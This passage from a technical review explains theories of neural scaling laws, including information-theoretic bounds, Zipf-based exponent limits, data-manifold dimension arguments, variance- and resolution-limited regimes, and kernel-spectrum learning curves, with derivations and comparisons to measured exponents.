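To bound the second term, they build the smaller network by sampling n units from the source in proportion to the units' weights. Averaging n samples leaves a squared error proportional to 1/n, which gives a bound of about 3K/n. The first term is small because many of the samples are repeats. For K = 100, a million samples contain on average no more than about 920 different units. Specifying the direction of each unit takes information roughly proportional to d, so the first term is about dK/D and depends only logarithmically on n.

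The network has N = dn parameters, so K/n equals dK/N. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound is

L − E ≲ dK/N + dK/D

For a compute budget C = ND, the sum is smallest when N and D both equal √C. The model and the dataset should therefore grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any theory with equal exponents for model size and data predicts the same split of compute between them. Here both exponents are 1, so the compute exponent is 0.5, and ten times the compute would leave 32 percent of the reducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla law, whose two exponents are also nearly equal, leaves about two thirds, so the theory overestimates how fast loss falls with compute. Jeon and Van Roy also minimize an upper bound as if it were the loss itself, which relies on their conjecture that the bound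 is tight up to logarithmic factors.

### From word frequencies to a limit on the exponents

By contrast, Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives how fast the loss can fall. The argument starts from Zipf's law, in which the k-th most frequent word has probability proportional to k^(−1/β) for some β between 0 and 1. After D tokens, most words with probability above 1/D have appeared. These are roughly the words up to rank D^β, so the vocabulary grows as D^β (Heaps' law), and the chance that the next word is new falls as D^(−(1−β)).

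New words raise the loss only if they bring something unpredictable. Dębowski illustrates this with the Santa Fe process, an artificial language in which each token is a number k paired with a bit. The numbers follow Zipf's law, and a coin toss permanently fixes the bit for each k. One can think of k as a topic and the bit as a fact about it. When a topic first comes up, an ideal predictor has to guess the fact, which adds an average of 0.69 nats of excess loss. Later mentions add none. The excess loss is therefore 0.69 nats times the probability of a new topic, and the data exponent is 1 − β.

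A model that can store only n facts does best to store the n most common. Its remaining error is the sum of k^(−1/β) over all frequency ranks k above n, which is proportional to n^(−(1−β)/β). If the number of stored facts is proportional to the number of parameters, the parameter exponent is (1−β)/β.

For the simplest Santa Fe process these exponents are exact. The last step of the proof is far more general, and needs only a version of Hilberg's hypothesis about the entropy of text. It gives a lower bound on the loss, and therefore upper limits on the exponents:

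α_D ≤ 1 − β and α_N ≤ (1 − β)/β

Compression programs applied to corpora of up to billions of tokens give a β of about 0.8, with little variation between languages. The scaling exponents can then be at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.095 and 0.076, are within these limits, although they came from fits without an irreducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.37 and 0.35, exceed them. If the Chinchilla exponents are right, β can be at most 0.63. A value that low is quite possible, because a compression program learns more slowly than an ideal predictor and so may overstate the power-law part of the entropy.

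The earlier steps from Zipf's law depend on stronger assumptions. Real words come in bursts, and allowing for this raises the limit on the data exponent. The step from vocabulary to entropy assumes that every fact contains some information that can't be inferred from the others, but much of what people write follows from other things they have written. Dębowski describes the Santa Fe picture as a mathematical abstraction, not a literal model of language. The final theorem also concerns the test passage with the highest expected loss, not a typical one.

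### Ideal learners and gradient descent

A lower bound on an ideal learner's loss also applies to a network trained by gradient descent. If Dębowski's assumptions hold for text, no improvement in training can push the loss below these limits. The upper bounds may not hold for such a network, because they apply to learners that perform perfect Bayesian inference or always find the rule with the fewest training errors.

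Jeon and Van Roy (2022) isolated this gap in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, an earlier version of their theory. They divided the expected loss into the source's own unpredictability, the error due to a limited model, the error due to limited data, and an "inferential error", which is the extra loss from using the network's actual output instead of the best prediction its parameters would allow. They lacked adequate tools to analyse the inferential error and set it to zero. They also trained small networks by gradient descent on up to about 150,000 examples from their artificial source. As compute increased, the best model size became proportional to the amount of data, within statistical error. This supports that split of compute between model size and data for their source, but it does not test the exponents for language.

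Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for a perceptron with discrete weights and an intermediate number of examples, the perfect solution coexists with a metastable state where training can get stuck. The data may then contain enough information to identify the right rule long before a practical algorithm finds it.

Compute is the hardest resource to include in these theories. Jeon and Van Roy measure it as parameters times examples, ignoring the computation needed for the Bayesian inference they assume. Dębowski represents it by the randomness that remains in the trained model once the training data are known, but considers the justification for this fragile. A better measure would count the steps needed to compute the model from the data, but Dębowski knows of no derivation of the compute law using that measure.

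## Does the dimension of the data set the exponent?

Learning can avoid the curse of dimensionality if natural data vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Photographs of one cup on a turntable under a lamp of varying brightness each contain thousands of numbers, but the cup's angle and the lamp's brightness determine them all. These photographs therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pictures. Such a surface is called a data manifold, and the number of independent directions on it is the intrinsic dimension, d.

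*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that this dimension sets the exponent for model size. In this theory, a network maps its inputs onto a data manifold, uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small regions, and makes a simple prediction in each. More parameters allow smaller regions, but the regions shrink very slowly when the manifold has many dimensions.

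### From cell size to an exponent

We can divide the inputs of a smooth function into cells of width h, as in the derivation of Stone's rate. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and there are N cells, then h = N^(−1/d). The simplest model stores one constant per cell. The function changes by an amount proportional to h across a cell, so the squared error is proportional to h², which equals N^(−2/d).

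A model that fits a sloping plane in each cell does better. The plane captures the function's slope, and the remaining error comes from curvature, which bends the function away from the plane by an amount proportional to h². The squared error is then proportional to h⁴:

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

A plane needs d + 1 numbers per cell instead of one, which changes the constant factor but not the exponent. *Precision Machine Learning* gives the general rule that polynomials of degree n leave an error of N^(−(n+1)/d) before squaring. Cross-entropy loss has the same exponent as squared error, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities.

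The exponent is 0.5 for d = 8 and only 0.1 for d = 40.

Sharma and Kaplan use the formula for planes because a network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. A ReLU is a common type of artificial neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function can have far more pieces than the network has parameters, but the network cannot adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan expect N, rather than the number of pieces, to set the resolution. They call this step from cells to real networks a conjecture.

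Fitting a plane in each cell gives an error of N^(−4/d) for any function of limited curvature. A function with some special simplicity may allow a much smaller error, so the prediction is α ≳ 4/d, with equality for functions that have no such simplicity.

The theory also explains why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. With d = 10, making the cells ten times narrower takes ten billion times as many parameters, so a modest range of cell widths covers a very large range of model sizes. The theory also implies that different network designs should have the same exponent if they find manifolds of the same dimension in the same data.

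### Measuring the dimension

Without an independent measurement of d, the theory would be circular. Sharma and Kaplan mostly used a method based on each data point's two nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ and r₂. Suppose the points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, μ^(−d). So

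fraction of points with r₂/r₁ greater than μ = μ^(−d)

On a two-dimensional surface, a quarter of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, only one point in 1,024 does. If μ is the ratio of the two distances, plotting the fraction of points with a ratio above μ against μ on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope −d, where d is the dimension. The density of points cancels out, as long as it hardly changes between the two neighbours.

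They applied the method to the activations of a trained network's final hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its output. On artificial data of known dimension, the method was fairly accurate up to about d = 20 and usually underestimated the dimension beyond that.

Measured this way, d depends on the task and the network as well as the data. For example, a classifier can discard all directions of variation that do not affect the label. Sharma and Kaplan accept this, and expect better network designs to have a smaller d and so a larger exponent. This weakens the theory's explanation of why different designs scale alike, because the explanation now requires those designs to find manifolds of similar dimension.

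### The tests

The cleanest test used artificial data. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights defined a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from an unlimited supply of examples. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α was close to the measured dimension. The measured dimension changed by only about 10 percent between the smallest and largest students.

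The number of inputs matched less well. It rose with 1/α with a slope of 5.48 instead of 4, partly because a random teacher is often a rather simple function of its inputs. When Sharma and Kaplan selected the most nonlinear of 5,000 teachers, the slope fell to 4.61. They also tested where the 4 comes from by replacing the squared error with the error raised to a power p. The argument from cells then gives α = 2p/d, and students of a teacher with d near 7 followed this formula.

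In these experiments the main assumptions hold by construction, because the inputs are continuous, the target is another network and the answers contain no noise. Photographs are a harder case. For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 4/α agreed well with the measured d. But even the smallest of these networks did better on the training pictures than on new ones, so limited data was already affecting the curve. On three other image collections the power laws were less clear. For stronger CIFAR-10 classifiers, other researchers found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. These fit the formula, but the two values come from different networks.

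The equality fails for language models. Kaplan and colleagues reported a parameter exponent α of 0.076, which would imply a dimension of 4/α ≈ 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using the final-layer activations for the last token of 10,000 texts. They found a dimension of at least 90, and the true gap may be wider because the method usually underestimates large dimensions. The result is consistent with the bound, which requires only that α be at least 0.044 when d = 90, but any dimension above 53 would have been too. The first attention layer had a dimension of about 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, but Sharma and Kaplan did not trust it as an estimate of the dimension that matters for predicting the next token.

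With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, which allows for an irreducible loss, 4/α is only 11.5. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) assumes d = 2/α and derives a dimension of about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results. Estimates of the dimension of text range from about 6 to 53, depending on the fit and the formula. All of them are below the dimension measured in the network.

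### Two exceptions

The exponent can be much larger than 4/d when a problem splits into parts. Suppose the function is a sum, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where x₁ varies on a manifold of dimension 3 and x₂ on one of dimension 6. The combined manifold has dimension 9, but a network can give each function its own share of the neurons and add the results. The two errors then fall as N^(−4/3) and N^(−4/6), and for large N the slower one dominates. The exponent is therefore 4 divided by the largest dimension among the parts, 6, instead of by their sum, 9.

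Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this by adding up teachers with three and six inputs. For the combinations 3+3, 3+3+3 and 3+6, the measured dimension was close to the sum of the parts' dimensions, while 4/α stayed near the largest of them. Text might have this kind of structure, which would explain why GPT-2's measured dimension exceeds 53. Sharma and Kaplan mention special structure in the data and the complexity of the transformer as possible reasons.

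The exponent can also be smaller than the bound allows. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x², and took the median loss of 1,000 networks at each of several widths. The function has one input, so d = 1 and the loss should fall at least as fast as N^(−4), where N is the number of hidden neurons, which is proportional to the number of parameters. With ReLUs, the loss fell as N^(−4) at first but soon slowed to N^(−1). With SiLUs, a smoothed version of the ReLU, it fell as N^(−1) throughout.

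This is consistent with the bound, which concerns the best fit a network could represent. A SiLU is shaped like a parabola near its lowest point, so a single one with extreme enough weights could match x² as closely as desired, but training does not find such weights.

Liu and Tegmark attribute the N^(−1) law to averaging. In the best two-neuron networks, the neurons were mirror images of each other, which makes the output symmetric, as x² is. They call such a successful small network a lottery ticket, since finding one depends on lucky starting weights. Suppose a wide network contains n of them, each computing x² plus an error with mean square e². If the errors are uncorrelated, the average of the n outputs has a mean squared error of

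e²/n

With n proportional to N, the loss falls as N^(−1). In support of this, networks with 40 neurons did about as well as the average of two 20-neuron networks, so the extra width helped little beyond its averaging effect. But networks with two neurons did far better than the average of two single-neuron networks.

The explanation has weak points. For some other functions, including x⁴, the loss levelled off, as it would if all the tickets shared an error that averaging cannot remove. The tickets were also highly correlated, and a network with 25 pairs of neurons seemed to contain only about three independent tickets. Liu and Tegmark open the current version with a note calling the theory "questionable", although the measurements stand.

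They also made a guess about language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/width would fall as N^(−1/3). The exponent is close to the Chinchilla value of about 0.34, but they say the match may be a coincidence.

### Four regimes

A loss that falls as 1/width also appears in a broader theory. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, hold either the data or the network fixed and enlarge the other, which gives four cases:

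| What grows | Condition | Regime | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Far more data than parameters | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width | Network far wider than the dataset is large | Variance-limited | 1 in width |
| Data | Far more parameters than data | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |
| Parameters | Far more data than parameters | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |

The variance-limited exponent does not depend on any property of the data. Fix the network and let the dataset grow. As in the classical case of a fixed number of parameters, the trained weights differ from their values at unlimited data by a random fluctuation δ of order 1/√D. If the test loss is a smooth function of the weights, its average over many possible datasets is

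L(D) − L(∞) ≈ L′⟨δ⟩ + ½ L″⟨δ²⟩

where L′ and L″ are the slope and curvature of the loss. The average of δ² is proportional to 1/D. The 1/√D part of δ is as often positive as negative and averages to zero, which leaves an average δ that is also proportional to 1/D. Both terms fall as 1/D, so the exponent is 1. The limit L(∞) is the loss of this particular network with unlimited data, which is usually well above the irreducible loss E.

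Width works the same way. As a network gets wider, its predictions approach a limit, and at width w they fluctuate around that limit by about 1/√w. The loss then approaches its own limit as 1/w. In a deep network the number of parameters, N, grows as the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 in N.

Bahri and colleagues found both laws in experiments. To test the data law, they trained networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger samples from standard image collections. To test the width law, they trained networks with layers of 64 to 11,585 neurons on just 100 examples and subtracted the loss of an infinitely wide network. The exponents were close to 1 for several network designs, datasets and loss functions.

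It is less clear where this regime begins for language models. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, yet the data exponent in the refitted law is 0.37, far below 1. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how people train networks in practice.

The resolution-limited data exponent comes from the distance between examples. Scatter D examples at random over a d-dimensional manifold. A ball of radius r around a new test point contains about D r^d of them, up to a constant, so the nearest example is at a distance of about

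r ≈ D^(−1/d)

A large network can fit every training example exactly. If the network's function and the true function both have a limited rate of change, they can differ at a test point by at most an amount proportional to r, the distance to the nearest training example. With D examples spread over a d-dimensional space, r typically shrinks as D^(−1/d). Bahri and colleagues use this to prove that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d).

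They expect the loss to fall faster in practice. The loss is lowest when the network matches the true function, so it grows with the square of a small difference between them, which gives D^(−2/d). If the network also interpolates accurately with linear pieces, the difference is proportional to r² and the loss to r⁴, or D^(−4/d). The same argument applies to model size if we assume that a network with N parameters can match the true function at about N points.

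Stone's rate for a function with two derivatives is slower, with an exponent of 4/(4 + d), because the examples contain noise that the learner has to average away. For d = 8, the exponent is 0.33 with noise and 0.5 without.

Teacher–student experiments with two to nine inputs gave exponents close to 4/d, both for data and for model size. Standard image datasets also gave power laws, with exponents that varied by dataset, which is consistent with a resolution-limited regime. But Bahri and colleagues found the relationship between 4/α_D and the measured dimension of these datasets "less clear", both for a plain four-layer network and for the stronger Wide ResNet. The exponent for data also increased with network width, up to a certain width. The image experiments therefore support the existence of the regime more than the formula for its exponent.

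All four regimes also occur in linear models with fixed features, where the spectrum of the kernel sets the resolution-limited exponents.

### Reading a dimension from an exponent

Some researchers now use the formula in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST, a family of models that learn chemistry by filling in missing tokens in text descriptions of molecules. To plan their largest model, the researchers trained 138 smaller ones, with 393,000 to 603 million parameters, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law that also accounts for poorly chosen training settings. The exponents were about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data.

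They interpret the data exponent as resolution-limited, which gives a dimension of at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4, and the parameter exponent as variance-limited. In their fit, the compute-optimal dataset size grows as the 1.75th power of model size (95 percent interval 1.34 to 2.30), whereas for Chinchilla the two grow at about the same rate. Since a manifold with so few dimensions should be easy to cover, they suspect that the training molecules cover it poorly, and they conclude that better and more varied data would help more than larger models.

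The practical advice follows from the fitted exponents even if the geometric explanation, which is less certain, is wrong. The value of 7.4 was calculated by assuming the theory, so it isn't evidence for it. Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 in the number of parameters for linear models, but for a deep network in the variance-limited regime they predict 1 in width, and so about 0.5 in parameters. The fitted law's predictions were also off by 29 percent on average, and the irreducible loss, on which the exponents depend, remained uncertain. Wadell and colleagues offer a second explanation for the ratio of 1.75 that doesn't involve dimension, in which the concepts in the data follow Zipf's law.

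*DIVER-1* (2025), which models electrical recordings from inside the brain, also treats the data exponent as a clue to the signals' intrinsic dimension.

### Is the target smooth?

The 4 in 4/d depends on the target function being smooth enough for planes to fit it well in small cells. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, assume much less. In the version they apply to language, the function may have sharp corners but cannot change faster than a fixed rate. For transformers on a d-dimensional manifold, they prove bounds that give

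α_D = 2/(2 + d) and α_N = 2/d

For large d these exponents are about half of 4/d.

They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on three text datasets, estimated d for each, and predicted the data exponents to within 0.02. Their predictions for model size, which they tested on other groups' published models, were less accurate. The data-exponent result is the best quantitative support for the dimension theory on text, but 0.02 is a fairly wide margin when exponents are small. Their formula gives d = 18 for an exponent of 0.10, but about 15 for 0.12 and 23 for 0.08. Cagnetta and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text.

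Both versions of the theory assume a certain degree of smoothness in next-token prediction. If only 4/d or only 2/(2 + d) fits a set of results, one can always say that the target is smoother or rougher than expected. A stricter test would measure smoothness separately, as Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension.

### Does text have a single dimension?

Sharma and Kaplan found a reason to doubt it in their own measurements. Activations from the last tokens of many different texts had a dimension of at least 90, but activations from the 1,024 tokens of a single passage had a dimension of about 7. The manifold may therefore look different at different scales. They also suggest it could be shaped like a pancake, so thin that only very large models can resolve its thickness. The effective dimension would then rise as models grow, and the exponent would fall.

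Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, estimated the local dimension of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. They counted how many other embeddings lay within a distance r of each one. On a smooth manifold of dimension d, this count grows as r^d, so its slope on logarithmic axes gives the local dimension. In GPT-2, the median estimate was 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones. At short distances, the estimate was below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter. Estimates also varied widely in three other models.

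A formal test for changes of slope rejected a smooth manifold around only 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and around 33 to 54 tokens in the other models. Robinson and colleagues note that the test could also reject a surface that is unbroken but very strongly curved. The variation in dimension is a more serious problem than these rejections for a theory that assumes a single d.

These results concern a model's input embeddings, while the scaling theory concerns the manifold in its final layer. A network might use context to smooth out the irregularities. Robinson and colleagues prove that longer context cannot remove them at every length, and that under certain conditions they generally persist into the output. By their stricter estimates of dimension, two of the four models meet those conditions.

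### A manifold made of tokens

A vocabulary is a finite set of separate points, so its dimension is zero at a small enough scale. Dividing the space between tokens into finer cells would not improve any prediction. The manifold picture can apply to text only because there are so many possible contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^n contexts of n tokens, and a network could arrange their representations so densely that they resemble a continuous surface.

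The network would also have to arrange contexts so that nearby ones have similar continuations. Changing "France" to "Finland" in "The capital of France is" alters one token but changes the likely next word from "Paris" to "Helsinki". If text contains many such separate facts, learning one may not help with nearby ones, and the loss may depend more on how many facts the network has learned than on the distance between examples.

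Both pictures may describe real data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) models a dataset with percolation theory, the mathematics of how random connections join points into clusters. Above a critical density of connections, one large cluster dominates, and the scaling law is the same as for data on a manifold. Below it, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a network learns each cluster as a separate task.

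## How does a power-law spectrum produce a power-law loss?

In linear models, theorists can calculate the whole loss curve from how strongly the model responds to each independent direction in the data and how much of the target function lies in each direction. If both quantities fall as power laws when the directions are ranked from strongest response to weakest, the loss also follows a power law.

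### Fixed features and kernels

A linear model makes the prediction

f(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + …

The features ψ are fixed functions of the input, and training changes only the weights w. The features can be complicated. In a random-feature model, for example, each feature is a neuron whose incoming weights keep their random starting values. Training minimises the squared error on the examples, often plus a penalty called the ridge, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and discourages large weights.

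The features define a kernel, K(x, x′) = Σ ψ_k(x)ψ_k(x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. The fitted function's value at a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, so it depends on the features only through K. Kernel regression can therefore use infinitely many features without computing any of them.

Very wide networks can behave in the same way. A small change in a network's parameters changes its output by the sum of each parameter's change times the output's derivative with respect to that parameter. These derivatives act as features, one per parameter. In a very wide network, so many parameters contribute to the output that each needs to move only slightly, and the derivatives hardly change during training. With infinite width and suitable starting weights, training a network until it fits every example gives the same function as kernel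 regression with the neural tangent kernel and no ridge. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) builds on this result.

### From two power laws to one exponent

Any kernel has a set of directions φ₁, φ₂, …, which are functions of the input that are uncorrelated over the data and have an average square of 1. Its eigenvalues, λ_k, say how strongly each direction contributes to the kernel:

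K(x, x′) = Σ λ_k φ_k(x)φ_k(x′), with λ_k ∝ k^(−b)

The target function is also a sum of these directions, with coefficients q_k. Suppose that its power in direction k, which is q_k², falls as k^(−a). Since the directions are uncorrelated, their squared errors simply add up. A model that gets the first n coefficients right and sets the others to zero has the loss

L(n) ∝ Σ_(k>n) k^(−a) ≈ n^(−(a−1))/(a − 1)

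This is again a sum over a ranked list, where the items are directions. The exponent is a − 1, and the target's total power is finite only if a is greater than 1.

If data are unlimited and the model has N features that cover the N largest directions, then n = N. If the features are unlimited and there are D examples without noise, the examples provide D equations, enough to determine about D coefficients. Infinitely many functions satisfy these equations. Without a ridge, kernel regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which equals Σ q_k²/λ_k. Using a direction with a tiny eigenvalue makes this sum large, so the fit relies on the directions with large eigenvalues, and n is roughly D. Both exponents are then the same:

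α_N = α_D = a − 1

Bahri and colleagues found a deeper reason for the equality in a noiseless linear model. A small model represents the target through N random features, and a small dataset represents it through D random points. Swapping the features and the points in the formula for one loss gives the formula for the other.

### Which directions does the model learn first?

Bordelon and colleagues calculated the average error in each direction separately. Apart from a factor that is the same for all directions, the fraction of direction k's power that remains after D examples is

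1/(1 + Dλ_k/κ)²

The model has learned a direction well when Dλ_k is much larger than κ, so it learns directions in order of eigenvalue. The quantity κ acts as an effective ridge. It is the actual ridge plus a contribution from directions that the model has not yet learned. When the actual ridge is zero, their equation for κ becomes

Σ_k Dλ_k/(κ + Dλ_k) = D

Each term on the left is close to 1 for a learned direction and close to 0 for an unlearned one. The sum is therefore approximately the number of learned directions, and it equals the number of examples.

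Learned directions still have a small error, which can matter if the target's power falls very steeply, so the exponent is the smaller of a − 1 and 2b. With a fixed ridge, κ stops shrinking as data accumulate, and the model learns only the directions with λ_k above roughly κ/D. The number of these directions grows as D^(1/b), which divides the exponent by b.

The order of learning is easiest to see when many directions share an eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the directions are waves on the sphere, with about d^k/k! of them at frequency k. Each frequency forms a group with a shared eigenvalue, so the loss falls in stages. With a Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions and a small ridge penalty, Bordelon and colleagues saw sharp drops near 20 and 210 examples, which are the numbers of directions in the first two groups. A larger penalty blurred the drops. The loss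 can follow a smooth power law only if the spectrum has no such large groups.

The theory also matched real networks, including a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons on artificial data and a network trained on up to 8,000 images of handwritten digits. The predictions for the digits used eigenvalues and target coefficients calculated from the whole dataset, including the test images. The theory thus predicts a learning curve from a known spectrum and target, but it does not predict the spectrum or the target.

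### Measured and predicted exponents for images

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019), Spigler, Geiger and Wyart used kernel regression to separate odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave nearly the same exponents.

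To predict these values, they computed the similarity between every pair of images in a large sample, found the directions of the resulting matrix, and measured how much of the labels' power lay beyond the first n directions. This gave a = 1.36 for MNIST and 1.07 for CIFAR-10, so the predicted exponents were 0.36 and 0.07. The agreement is good in absolute terms, but when exponents are this small, a slight difference greatly changes the amount of data needed. Halving the loss takes about 20 times as much data at an exponent of 0.07 as at 0.1.

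Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, measured both decays for several datasets, and their results help explain why the choice of kernel mattered so little. On MNIST, changing from a polynomial to a Gaussian kernel raised b from 1.2 to 1.65 but only lowered a − 1 from 0.36 to 0.32. For a dataset of superconducting materials, b was 2.7 and a − 1 was about 0.25. Without noise or a ridge, the loss exponent depends on the target's decay, and the eigenvalues mainly determine the order of the directions. Two kernels that rank the directions similarly should therefore have similar loss exponents.

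The target's decay may come largely from the inputs. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of another image dataset into fewer, broader ones, the data exponent of a deep network did not visibly change, but adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly.

### How dimension enters the spectrum

The spectrum also connects the linear theory to the data manifold. A kernel that has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional manifold must have eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as

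k^(−(1 + t/d))

The spectrum is flatter in higher dimensions because there are more waves at each frequency. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to F grows as F^d, so the k-th wave has a frequency of about k^(1/d). For the kernel to have t derivatives, the strength of its waves must fall at least as fast as F^(−(d+t)), which is k^(−(1+t/d)).

Bahri and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues of typical kernels fall no faster than this limit requires. They also give the target random coefficients of equal average size on the original features. The target's power in each direction is then proportional to the eigenvalue, so a = b and both scaling exponents are t/d. Their tests with random features on shrunken MNIST images supported the link between the spectrum and the two exponents, but they took the targets from the model itself. With the real labels that Cui and colleagues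 studied, a and b clearly differ.

Spigler and colleagues obtained a similar result in terms of the target's smoothness. For random targets with about s derivatives, sampled on a regular grid, the exponent is 2s/d if the kernel does not limit it. With MNIST's 784 pixels as the dimension, an exponent of 0.4 would require about 157 derivatives, which is implausible. They estimated an effective dimension of about 15 from the distances between neighbouring images, and at that dimension three derivatives are enough. For CIFAR-10, they estimated a dimension of 35 instead of 3,072, which reduces the required number of derivatives from about 154 to about two.

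### A solvable model with both resources

The derivations so far assume that one resource is limited and the other is unlimited. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) calculated the loss when both are limited.

The spectra of CIFAR-10 images and of Wikipedia text converted into GPT-2's token embeddings followed a power law from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, with no gap between important directions and noise. A spectrum can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than each input has numbers, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Taking random linear combinations of those numbers did not extend the spectrum, but passing the images through random ReLU neurons did. The power law then continued up to the number of neurons or the number of images, whichever was smaller.

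The nonlinear step is hard to analyse, so their model replaces it with a large hidden source. Each example consists of M latent numbers whose variances fall as k^(−(1+α)). The label is a random weighted sum of all M. The learner sees only N random linear combinations of the latent numbers, and fits the labels of D examples by regression with a ridge. When M is much larger than N and D, and the ridge has its best value, the simulated loss follows

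L(N, D) = L₀ (1/N + 1/D)^α

If N is much smaller than D, the loss levels off at L₀N^(−α), and adding more data no longer helps. If D is much smaller than N, the loss levels off at L₀D^(−α).

This formula couples parameters and data, whereas the Chinchilla law has a separate term for each. The two formulas differ most when the resources are balanced. With α = 0.35 and N = D, unlimited data would remove 22 percent of the loss, compared with half in a sum of two equal terms. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a coupled formula to language models, but with different exponents for the two resources.

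With a well-chosen ridge, the best use of a fixed product ND is to keep N and D equal, because each new example helps to determine one more direction and the model needs one more feature to represent it. Without a ridge, equal N and D is the worst choice, because the loss peaks sharply there. The model has just enough features to fit every example exactly, and it overfits the randomness of the features even when the labels contain no noise. A well-chosen ridge removes this peak. This analysis assumes that training has fully converged, so it does not cover training compute as such.

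The power law ends when the latent directions run out. For N and D below M, the improved formula is

L(N, D) = L₀ [(1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α]

Once N and D both exceed M, the learner can determine every latent direction, and the loss drops to zero. If the labels contain noise, the loss instead falls as 1/D, as it does for any problem with a fixed number of unknowns. If only one of N and D exceeds M, the other still limits the loss. Maloney and colleagues suggest fitting this formula to language models to estimate M for text.

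In simulated data, the distance between nearest neighbours shrank as D^(−α/12), whatever the number of latent directions, M. The intrinsic dimension was therefore about 12/α, even when M was in the thousands. The exponent α is inversely proportional to the dimension, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory, but the constant is about 12 instead of 4.

Maloney and colleagues found a weakness in the model when they used it to generate inputs of 784 numbers and passed them through 20,000 random ReLU neurons. The power law in the spectrum continued beyond 784, as it does for real images, but the loss stopped falling at about 784 examples. When they did the same with images of sevens and nines from MNIST, the loss kept falling. Their explanation is that the artificial inputs had already lost information that the labels depended on, whereas the pixels of a digit contain nearly everything needed to identify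 it. So a long power-law spectrum keeps the loss falling only if the target also lies in the directions that the spectrum adds.

### Noise and the ridge

Noise in the labels makes it costly to learn many directions. If the noise has variance σ², estimating one coefficient from D examples adds an error of about σ²/D. A model that fits n directions then has an excess loss of about

n^(−(a−1)) + σ²n/D

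The first term shrinks as n grows, while the second, the noise term, increases. They balance when n is proportional to D^(1/a), which gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). The ridge controls n. Without a ridge, the model fits about D directions, so the noise term stays near σ² as D grows and the loss levels off.

Cui and colleagues worked out the possible cases. The table assumes that a − 1 is less than 2b:

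| Labels | Ridge | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | a − 1 |
| No noise | Fixed | (a − 1)/b |
| Noise | Best value for each D | (a − 1)/a |
| Noise | Fixed | The smaller of (a − 1)/b and (b − 1)/b |
| Noise | None | 0 (plateau) |

The exponents for noisy labels apply only once D is large enough for noise to matter, so a learning curve can begin with one exponent and end with a smaller one. Without a ridge, the change happens roughly when D^(−(a−1)) has fallen to σ². For a − 1 = 0.36 and σ² = 0.01, that is about 360,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

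Statisticians had long known the slower rate, while Spigler, Bordelon and their colleagues had found a faster one. Cui and colleagues showed that the difference came from the noise, not from worst-case versus average-case analysis, as some had thought. Their result also agrees with Stone's. For a target with s derivatives, a − 1 is 2s/d, so (a − 1)/a is 2s/(2s + d).

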